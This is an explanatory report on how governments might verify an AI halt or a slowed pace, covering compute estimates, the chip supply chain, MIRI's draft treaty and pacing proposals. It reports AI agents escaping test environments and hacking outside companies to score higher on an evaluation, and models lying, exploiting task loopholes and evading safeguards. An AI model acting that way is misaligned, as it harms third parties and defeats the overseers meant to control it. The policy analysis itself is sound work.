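# Hardware safeguards and international verification as alternatives to halting AI development

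## The choice between a halt and verified limits

Frontier AI development is the training and improvement of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and software agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Governments worried about where it is heading have two broad options for acting together. They could agree to a halt, which would stop frontier development for a fixed time or indefinitely (many writers call this a pause). Or they could let it continue under limits, some built into the computer chips, that each government can check the others are keeping. Which option is workable depends a good deal on how companies build the models and who makes the machinery.

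### How developers train and run a model

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts these strengths, which are numbers called weights. The network makes a prediction, then an algorithm measures the error and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. Training repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

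The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which over 100 independent experts contributed, divides AI development into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network a vast body of text, images and other data to produce a base model with broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by training it on chosen examples or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). Using the finished model, which is called inference, also takes computing power.

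The experts found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, known as inference, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more pre-training. Reasoning systems, for example, solve harder problems by working through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. A rule that counts only pre-training therefore misses a growing part of what makes a model capable. Verification is also difficult because the same chips can be used for both training and inference. An inspector who knows that a building is full of AI chips still does not know whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

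AI chips are processors specialised for performing huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Analysts often measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022 at about $34,000. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025. Data centres house thousands of these chips and provide the power, cooling and fast connections they need to work together on one computation. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need as much electricity as the population of Seattle and will have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4.

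### Estimating the size of a training run

The word "compute" covers the computing power that goes into training or running models. The unit for a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and a simple product gives the total:

**training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × training time in seconds**

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives typical values. An H100 chip peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Real training runs achieve between 20% and 60% of that peak, because chips wait for data from memory and some calculations have to follow others. A state-of-the-art run usually lasts two to four months.

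Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% of peak, those chips perform 16,384 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 6.6 × 10^18, operations per second, and the run would take 67 days. It would take 45 days at 60% and 134 days at 20%. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates, but not how efficiently Meta used the chips, could therefore be wrong about the total compute by a factor of up to three. The number format adds to the uncertainty, since 8-bit arithmetic typically runs twice as fast as 16-bit on the same chip.

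An estimate of training compute can be cross-checked using the size of the model and its training data. Processing each token (a word or piece of a word) takes about two operations per weight in the forward pass through the network and about four in the backward pass, when the algorithm works out the corrections. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × the number of weights in use × the number of tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, this shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a fuller calculation. But developers often treat the details of a model's design and the size of its training data as trade secrets. Chip numbers and running times are less sensitive, and a company that rents out data centres can supply some of them without seeing the model. For that reason, rules that rivals must check tend to rely on the hardware figures.

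Time is the one factor in the formula that developers cannot extend very far. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. A thousand H100s working for nine months at 40% of peak would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This is just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and imposes extra duties on its developer. A run a hundred times larger would need far more chips, or far better ones, so controlling chips is a way to control the size of runs.

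### Why regulators reach for compute

The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, argues that compute is a more promising target for regulators than data, algorithms or people. Frontier models cannot do without compute, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Compute is also physical, so a chip can be in only one place at a time, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset. Governments can stop the sale of chips, and large clusters need buildings and power lines that are hard to hide. Operations can also be counted, unlike insight.

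Two of these claims, about detecting data centres and withholding chips, can be tested. Epoch AI maintains a database of AI data centres, based largely on satellite images and public permits, and estimates that it covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026 (plausible range 30% to 79%). That is a lot for a private group with no inspectors, but it leaves about half the total unaccounted for. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity into China by the end of 2025. Export controls have clearly had an effect, but the middle estimate of smuggled capacity, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is roughly a third of China's total.

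A deeper weakness is that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is what governments care about. As algorithms improve, the same ability takes fewer operations every year. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and advise against treating a fixed number of FLOP as a fixed level of danger. The problem is worse for an international agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, more actors can break the rules with smaller and less conspicuous facilities. They expect the search for hidden facilities to fail before other controls do.

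The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists two newer techniques, distillation and decentralised training, among the reasons that many AI projects now depend less on large central facilities. In distillation, developers train a cheap model on the outputs of a stronger one. This spreads existing abilities but cannot by itself advance the frontier, because it needs the stronger model first. Decentralised training splits a run across several sites.

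### A supply chain with few suppliers

Compute is unusually governable for now because so few companies can produce it. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design chips but leave the manufacturing to one firm, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which does most of this work in Taiwan. TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit features smaller than a virus onto silicon with light. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes these machines. The most expensive component of the finished chip is high-bandwidth memory, which is very fast and comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor in a single package. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or quality. They conclude that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre, and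 in the worst case could stop production.

If sales keep growing at their recent rate, a system that registered only new chips would cover most of the world's computing power within a year or so of starting, even though some 20 million chips already exist. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, about three-fifths of all the capacity ever sold will, at any moment, be less than a year old. The older chips would still be enough for some very large training runs.

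The exception is China. US restrictions cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC, and it now makes its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain. Ascend chips accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. By the same group's customs-based estimate, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including what China makes itself. Those shares make the case for supply-chain control look slightly stronger than it is, because Washington and its allies cannot control Huawei's production without China's consent. That production is small, but it grows as Chinese manufacturing improves.

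### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes three tasks that people often conflate when discussing AI agreements. Monitoring means observing what chips are doing. Verification means establishing that a party's claims about its compliance are true, and between rivals it cannot rely on anyone's word. Enforcement means preventing a breach or penalizing whoever commits one.

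Suppose a company declares that a data centre only runs existing models for customers. Metering the site's electricity use is monitoring. Verification means that inspectors from a rival country can satisfy themselves that no training took place, for example by combining the meter readings with network records and repeating a sample of the computations. Enforcement could be a chip that stops working without a valid licence, or a trade sanction imposed after a violation. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. A rival who suspects the owner of tampering with the meter will not trust its readings, even if they are accurate, and proof of a violation changes little if nobody is willing to act on it.

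Most existing law does not provide for verification. The EU's 10^25 threshold relies on figures that companies supply about themselves, as did the reporting rules that President Biden introduced in 2023 and President Trump's administration revoked in January 2025. Ansari found no independent technical means of checking such figures in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom. The lack of technical checks may be tolerable within a country, where the government can send auditors and protect whistleblowers, but it would not be tolerable between the United States and China. Experts disagree widely about whether chips themselves could provide these checks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

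### Two answers that need the same checks

A halt to AI development would need verification too, so it is not a simple fallback if limits prove too hard to verify. Each party would want to know that the others had stopped, while data centres presumably kept serving existing models on chips that could also train new ones. Parties could avoid that problem by switching the chips off and checking that they stay off, which is far easier to confirm, but they would lose the use of those chips. Verifying limits requires finer measurements, such as the size of a training run or whether a developer met safety conditions before starting it. Under either arrangement, somebody has to know where the chips are and look for undeclared ones. Researchers have drafted a treaty for a halt, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a plan for pacing, meaning that development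 continues at a limited speed or only after developers meet set conditions.

The idea of pacing AI development entered mainstream politics with an open letter on 28 July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts the alarming disclosures that preceded it. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, as its models were writing more than 80% of its code. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score better on an evaluation.

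In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies wrote that those companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Their only request was that Washington support work with other countries on technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development as AI systems take over more of it. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day and more than 1,200 soon after, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies.

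The signatories did not call for a halt or an immediate slowdown. Some coverage missed this. ABC7 ran a CNN report under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), with a caption that said they were urging the government to slow the pace of development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of slowing later. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race.

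The signatories turned to government because no company or country wants to slow down alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all slowed together, but each does better by pressing on whatever the others do. A promise to slow down is therefore worth little unless the others can see that it is being kept. The signatories did not name a compute threshold or a chip mechanism, or say which countries would have to take part and who would do the checking.

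## Specifying a halt

Before anyone can check a halt, the parties have to define precisely which work stops and which may continue, who does the checking, and what would end the restrictions. The most detailed attempt to do this comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that a superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. In November 2025 its governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The team wants to keep anyone from building one until there is a safe way to do it, which it thinks could take decades.

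Under the draft, people could keep using existing AI services, such as current versions of ChatGPT, and factories could keep making AI chips. The draft would stop the training of large new models and research that could make smaller ones much more capable.

### The limits on training

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models by their abilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so they limit compute instead. Article IV sets one limit for training in general and a lower one for post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.

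| Size of run (FLOP) | Rule in the draft | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No report or approval | Up to 18 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10^23, if it is post-training | Ban | More than 6 months |
| Above 10^24 | Ban | More than 5 years |

The draft allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s. At 40% of each chip's peak of about 10^15 operations per second, a 16-chip cluster performs 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, so it needs about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of peak, and get 7.3 days and two years. They count each 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer who switches to this faster format reaches the limit sooner but cannot perform more operations under it.

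The owner of a small, unmonitored cluster could thus easily carry out a run that needed approval, but would need years to complete a banned one. The post-training limit is weaker, because the same 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^23 in six months, or in 73 days on the faster assumptions. Anyone with a copy of a strong open-weight model could break that limit on unmonitored hardware. The limits also apply to each run, and the draft's definitions leave unclear whether successive runs on one model count together. Unless negotiators close that gap, a developer could split a long course of reinforcement learning into several permitted runs.

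The ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, far below the present frontier. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had passed that limit by mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts the number above 10^25 at about 30. Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times the limit in 2024, and the 16,384 chips that Meta used would have passed the limit in less than two days. Developers seldom disclose the size of their largest runs, so any figure for 2026 is an estimate. If the compute in frontier runs has kept doubling every six months, a run in mid-2026 as close to the frontier as Llama's was two years earlier would take about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 600 times the limit. Once complete, the Stargate site in Abilene could exceed 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in the time it took to train GPT-4.

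For new models, this is a rollback more than a freeze. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low figure to leave a margin for better algorithms. They point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Older and larger AI models could be kept, but their owners could do little to improve them. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, 10^23 FLOP is less than 0.3% of the original training compute and covers about 40 billion tokens. A company could use that to teach the model recent facts, but not to do the heavy post-training that has produced much of the recent progress.

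Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, and either could refuse. The developer would have to show them all the training code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away, but they could still remember what they had read, and companies guard their training methods closely. An international technical body could exempt safe uses, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and let them exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

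### Bringing the chips under inspection

Article V covers any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity if the chips share a site, have fast connections between them or work together over a network. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would count. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters on their territory, register them and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Each government would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction.

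The limit of 16 chips is a compromise. Very few individuals own that many, so the rule would spare hobbyists. But the limit is well below the size of site that Scher and colleagues are confident inspectors could find. They expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search could become quite difficult below 100. A higher limit would allow more training at unmonitored sites, and one with 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

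Other articles cover the supply and use of chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and the two lead governments could cap annual production. At declared sites, continuous checks would have to show that nobody was using the chips for banned training. If the available methods could not show this, the owner would have to switch the chips off. This rule puts the burden of proof on the owner and could let the halt begin before the checking technology is mature, but it would leave data centres idle.

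### Restricting research

Limits on compute become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued during a halt, a permitted training run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model as capable as Llama 3.1 405B after a little over three years, and one that now needs 6 × 10^26 FLOP after about six. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of seven.

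Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose models, decentralised training, AI chip manufacturing and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which could continue under supervision, and "banned" research, which governments would have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching or publishing. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. The boundary is not yet clear. For example, the commentary extends the ban to algorithms used at inference, but the article lists only training methods, a difference that would matter a great deal for reasoning models.

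Verifying a halt to research would involve monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development, although some 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors inside selected organisations. Governments could also offer whistleblowers money and asylum. A gentler precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects.

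This is probably the hardest part of the draft to verify. Inspectors can detect a data centre by its power use and track a chip by its serial number, but a few people can work out a better algorithm with little equipment, and interviews are weak evidence that they have not done so.

### Who decides, and what ends the halt

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. It would appoint the head of the technical body, who could change the compute limits for up to 30 days in an emergency. After that, either government could veto the change. Both would also gather their own intelligence to check on each other, and could call for inspections at short notice. A government would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving, during which the others could act to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

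Scher and colleagues give no end date. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once several conditions hold:

- researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, have solved problems successfully for years and agree on what works
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models
- a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to take over development

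They leave the details open, and world leaders might add other conditions, such as a plan for unemployment. Relaxing the limits would need both governments' consent, so either could prolong the halt by remaining unconvinced.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause, during which laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules. But they did not define "more powerful", and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took, so nobody could have said exactly which training runs had to stop. No leading laboratory paused, and the letter's main effect was to bring the idea into public debate.

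*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for measures to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while governments build the institutions to control it. A fixed term gives companies and governments a date to plan around, and nobody has to certify that alignment is solved. But it could expire too early or hold back safe systems for years, since no one knows how long alignment research will take.

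Under the "Compute Pause Button", governments would set up control over AI chips in advance and use it only if they later judged a halt necessary. MIRI's draft would similarly allow mechanisms for the Executive Council to disable chips remotely when it cannot verify compliance. Preparing a button requires much less of governments than a treaty that stops training immediately, but it relies on them to recognise the danger in time. Scher and colleagues object to waiting because developers cannot reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear.

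### The case for stopping

The argument for a halt starts from the size of the possible loss. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. Of those who answered, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions, but regulators of nuclear power and other hazardous industries act on far smaller risks. A reader who accepts even a fraction of that 10% has a serious reason to consider a halt.

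A halt would also be easier to verify if it started early. Checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous. Once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, or can do much of the work of AI research, governments have to supervise inference as well as training. Each year of delay also means that more people and organizations own more chips.

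Events since publication support the warning but weaken the draft. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because it was not obvious in August 2025 that existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. If the leading companies are now close to automating AI research, as their employees suggested in a letter in July 2026, limits on new training would no longer be enough. Inspectors would also have to know what existing models were working on, which Scher and colleagues concede would require more invasive measures and might be impossible.

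They also argue that a halt has to be global. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years. The agreement itself would have to address how to deal with states that refuse to join.

### Objections and replies

The obvious drawback of a halt is losing the good that better models would have done, in medicine for example. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, but argue that people would keep today's models and that specialised systems could go on improving. That would preserve much of the benefit, but not discoveries that depend on more capable general-purpose models, and the loss would grow with each year of a halt that might last decades. Whether a halt is worth this loss depends mostly on how likely one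 thinks a catastrophe is.

It is also unclear how the time gained by a halt would be used. The draft assigns the technical body to improve verification but sets out no comparable programme for alignment, although the end of the halt depends on it. Safety researchers may need new advanced models to study, which a halt would deny them, but they still have much to learn from existing ones. Users can still trick current systems into ignoring their safeguards, and developers have not stopped models from lying or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. A halt would give researchers time to work on these failures without a new generation of models arriving every few months.

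Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be both capable enough to solve alignment and trustworthy enough to be given the work. They call the plan an irresponsible gamble.

The conditions for lifting the halt are vague, and critics can fairly say the proposal lacks an exit plan. "Established consensus" about alignment may never arrive because experts disagree so widely, and each government would be tempted to judge the evidence by its own interests. A review conference every three years would at least force the parties to revisit the question. Scher and colleagues would rather prepare for a long halt and end it early than prepare for a short one and have to extend it. That is sensible if the danger is as great as they believe, but governments would have to commit without knowing how much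 they would have to give up.

A halt could also end in a burst of progress. Chips would keep accumulating, and developers could use them all at once when the limits were lifted or the agreement collapsed. A site with 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak would pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours and 10^26 in about a month, leaving other governments very little time to respond. The draft has several provisions against this, including the cap on chip production, the ban on more efficient chip designs and the notice period for withdrawal, but none of them removes existing chips. Destroying those chips and the chip factories could extend the time needed to break out to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against it because they think monitoring can work and the chips are useful, so the risk of a burst remains. A plan that keeps development moving slowly, such as AI 2040's Plan A, would build up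 less potential for a burst.

The limits on research raise the hardest questions of principle. They would restrict what scientists may publish and teach, and officials would monitor the careers of people who have committed no offence. American law offers a partial precedent, since some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. But the courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. A case over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb might have decided the question, but the government dropped it in 1979.

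Scher and colleagues say that such bans are normally a bad idea but that this one is necessary. They also argue that an uncontrolled race threatens freedom more than the ban does, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. Without the ban, governments would have to keep lowering the compute limits, and within some years they would be inspecting ordinary consumer computers.

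Neither the US nor the Chinese government was ready to accept such terms when the draft appeared. MIRI proposes to reach an agreement in stages. The two governments would first track their own chips and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate verified limits.

### Asking a court for a halt

Some companies and campaigners have acted without waiting for a treaty. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment. A month later Florida, which was already suing the company over the safety of ChatGPT, asked a judge for a temporary order against building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). A spokesperson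 answered that OpenAI had paused its most capable training and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place, which left the company to decide when the safeguards were good enough.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's law against unfair competition and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., 2026) cites the July escape of OpenAI's agents and statements by the companies' executives,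 such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

The suit has the same definition problem as the 2023 letter. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including developing artificial general intelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. None of the five is defined by a measurable limit, such as a number of FLOP, so a judge who agreed with the plaintiffs would still have to work out which projects must stop. An order would also bind only the companies named in the case, so Chinese developers could continue.

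As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims and no defendant had filed a response. Florida's motion was also pending, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October, seeking a narrower order that would bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

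## Specifying a slower pace instead of a halt

Governments that let development continue must settle several questions they could leave aside under a ban: what event or level of ability brings the rules into force, what evidence of safety a developer must produce, how long the developer must wait before the next step, and who can refuse permission. The employees' letter of July 2026 answered none of these questions.

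Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts the possible rules into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. An input limit reduces the resources, such as chips, that go into improving AI. A safety gate holds a developer back until it meets a standard, and a speed limit caps how much progress is allowed in a given time. Leicht would combine them in sequence, and warns that if no workable version is ready, politicians will choose a crude one, such as shutting down one or two laboratories.

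### Amodei's two essays

The best-known plan comes from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks. He compares studying their risks then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that OpenAI's agents had hacked into outside companies that July. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce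 the danger.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing group METR, the kind of access that employees have. These evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. In the third, the democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China, while recognizing that compliance is hard to verify. He would keep US export controls in place.

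Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with five principles for a US law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes and assesses them for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
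2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
3. Companies would have a legal duty to admit embedded evaluators.
4. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could make the wait much longer.
5. The pace of the frontier would depend on safety: government could block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

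Suppose a company finished a much stronger model on 1 March. It could sell the model to customers as soon as it passed the other checks, but its researchers would have to use older models to develop the next one until 30 April, or until 30 May under the longer wait. This would give people some time to examine each model before it helped to shape its successor. The trigger needs refining, because "significantly greater capabilities" has no agreed measure. A company could also make a series of small improvements, none large enough to require a wait.

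The government could stop commercial releases, training and internal use that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants a defined administrative procedure so that officials cannot decide arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland supports the power but expects contested judgement calls even with such a procedure, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. The law would also be a minimum. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliant companies should still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

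Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that a halt would deprive the world of great benefits, and that careful developers can make AI safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. His point about authoritarian states counts mainly against a halt by the United States alone. It has less force against MIRI's draft treaty, which would also bind China, unless such a treaty is unattainable or China could cheat on it. The main dispute is over whether careful developers can make AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and that researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with confidence how to align a superintelligent AI.

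Amodei also runs a company that these rules would bind. A halt would keep Anthropic from building the models it hopes to sell next, whereas a short wait would cost it much less. Investors did not seem alarmed by the November essay. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This does not make Amodei's argument wrong, but his confidence that developers can make AI safe should carry less weight than the same view from someone without a financial stake.

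### What each proposal would limit

The AI Futures Project has quantified several alternatives to a halt. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) gives four options that the US government could impose domestically without waiting for China. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) develops a version of one of these options, the compute limit, in more detail. The group's international proposal, Plan A, appears in its scenario *AI 2040*.

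| Proposal | What it limits | Level | What an auditor must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause (August, option 1) | Compute used for anything except serving customers | 0% | All chips are running finished models for customers |
| Reserved compute (August, option 2) | Compute left after minimum shares for customers (70%) and published safety work (25%) | 5% | Each share is real, and the safety work is public |
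| Research cap (Larsen and Dean) | Share of compute spent on improving capabilities | 15% | Which jobs improve capabilities |
| Age rule (August, option 3) | Models used to automate AI research | At least 9 months old | Which model did which work, and when its training ended |
| Waiting period (Amodei) | New, much stronger models used to improve later ones | 60–90 days | The same, and whether the model is much stronger |
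| Risk ceiling (August, option 4) | Estimated risk of existential catastrophe | For example, 1% a month | Whether the estimate is sound |
| Plan A | Ability of the best permitted model | A ceiling that the US and China raise together | What models in both countries can do |

The percentages are first guesses, and the group's figures vary. Rodriguez and Cox summarise an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, suggested reserving 80% of compute for customers and 20% for research. Larsen and Dean's example company spends about two-thirds of its compute on improving capabilities, so a 15% cap would cut that work by more than three-quarters. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) by about a year.

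A cap set as a share of compute allows more AI research as the company's total compute grows. If the example company's total rose 2.5-fold a year, as global sales of AI computing power have since 2024, then 15% of it would equal the old research budget after about 19 months. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests limiting AI research to 10% of the level of compute spending at the end of 2026, so the limit would stay fixed as the company grew. Risk also accumulates under the risk ceiling, so a company that stayed just under 1% a month would run a risk of about 11% over a year.

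Another option is to write the rule now and apply it only if a danger appears. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed that researchers first identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. Below the thresholds nothing would change, and IFP expects that even research slowed this way might improve AI much faster than today. That makes the rule easier to accept, but researchers would still have to choose the thresholds, which is the hardest part.

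Plan A goes further than any of the domestic options. Each government would know where almost all the other's AI chips were and could inspect the data centres that held them. Companies would keep training and selling models below the shared ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes the two governments raising the ceiling until the mid-2030s, then holding it at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Huge numbers of AI systems at that level would work on alignment inside closely guarded data centres, and superintelligence would come in 2040 at the earliest.

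Plan A therefore includes a halt, but at a much higher level of AI ability than MIRI proposes. It would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, whereas MIRI would ban the publication of better training methods.

Supporters of a slower pace worry about moving too slowly as well as too fast. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran little more than two years after it took effect, and an AI agreement could fail as quickly. The AI Futures Project assumes that each side might hide about 1.5% of its chips, and calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. Plan A aims to solve alignment within that time. MIRI's doubts about entrusting alignment research to AI systems also apply to this plan.

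### Why ability and research are harder to check than compute

An auditor can count chips and operations but cannot measure a model's ability directly. Evaluators have to choose tests, and a developer who knows the tests could train a model to score just below the limit. Lifland and colleagues suggest an index that combines many tests, preferably including some private ones that developers cannot prepare for.

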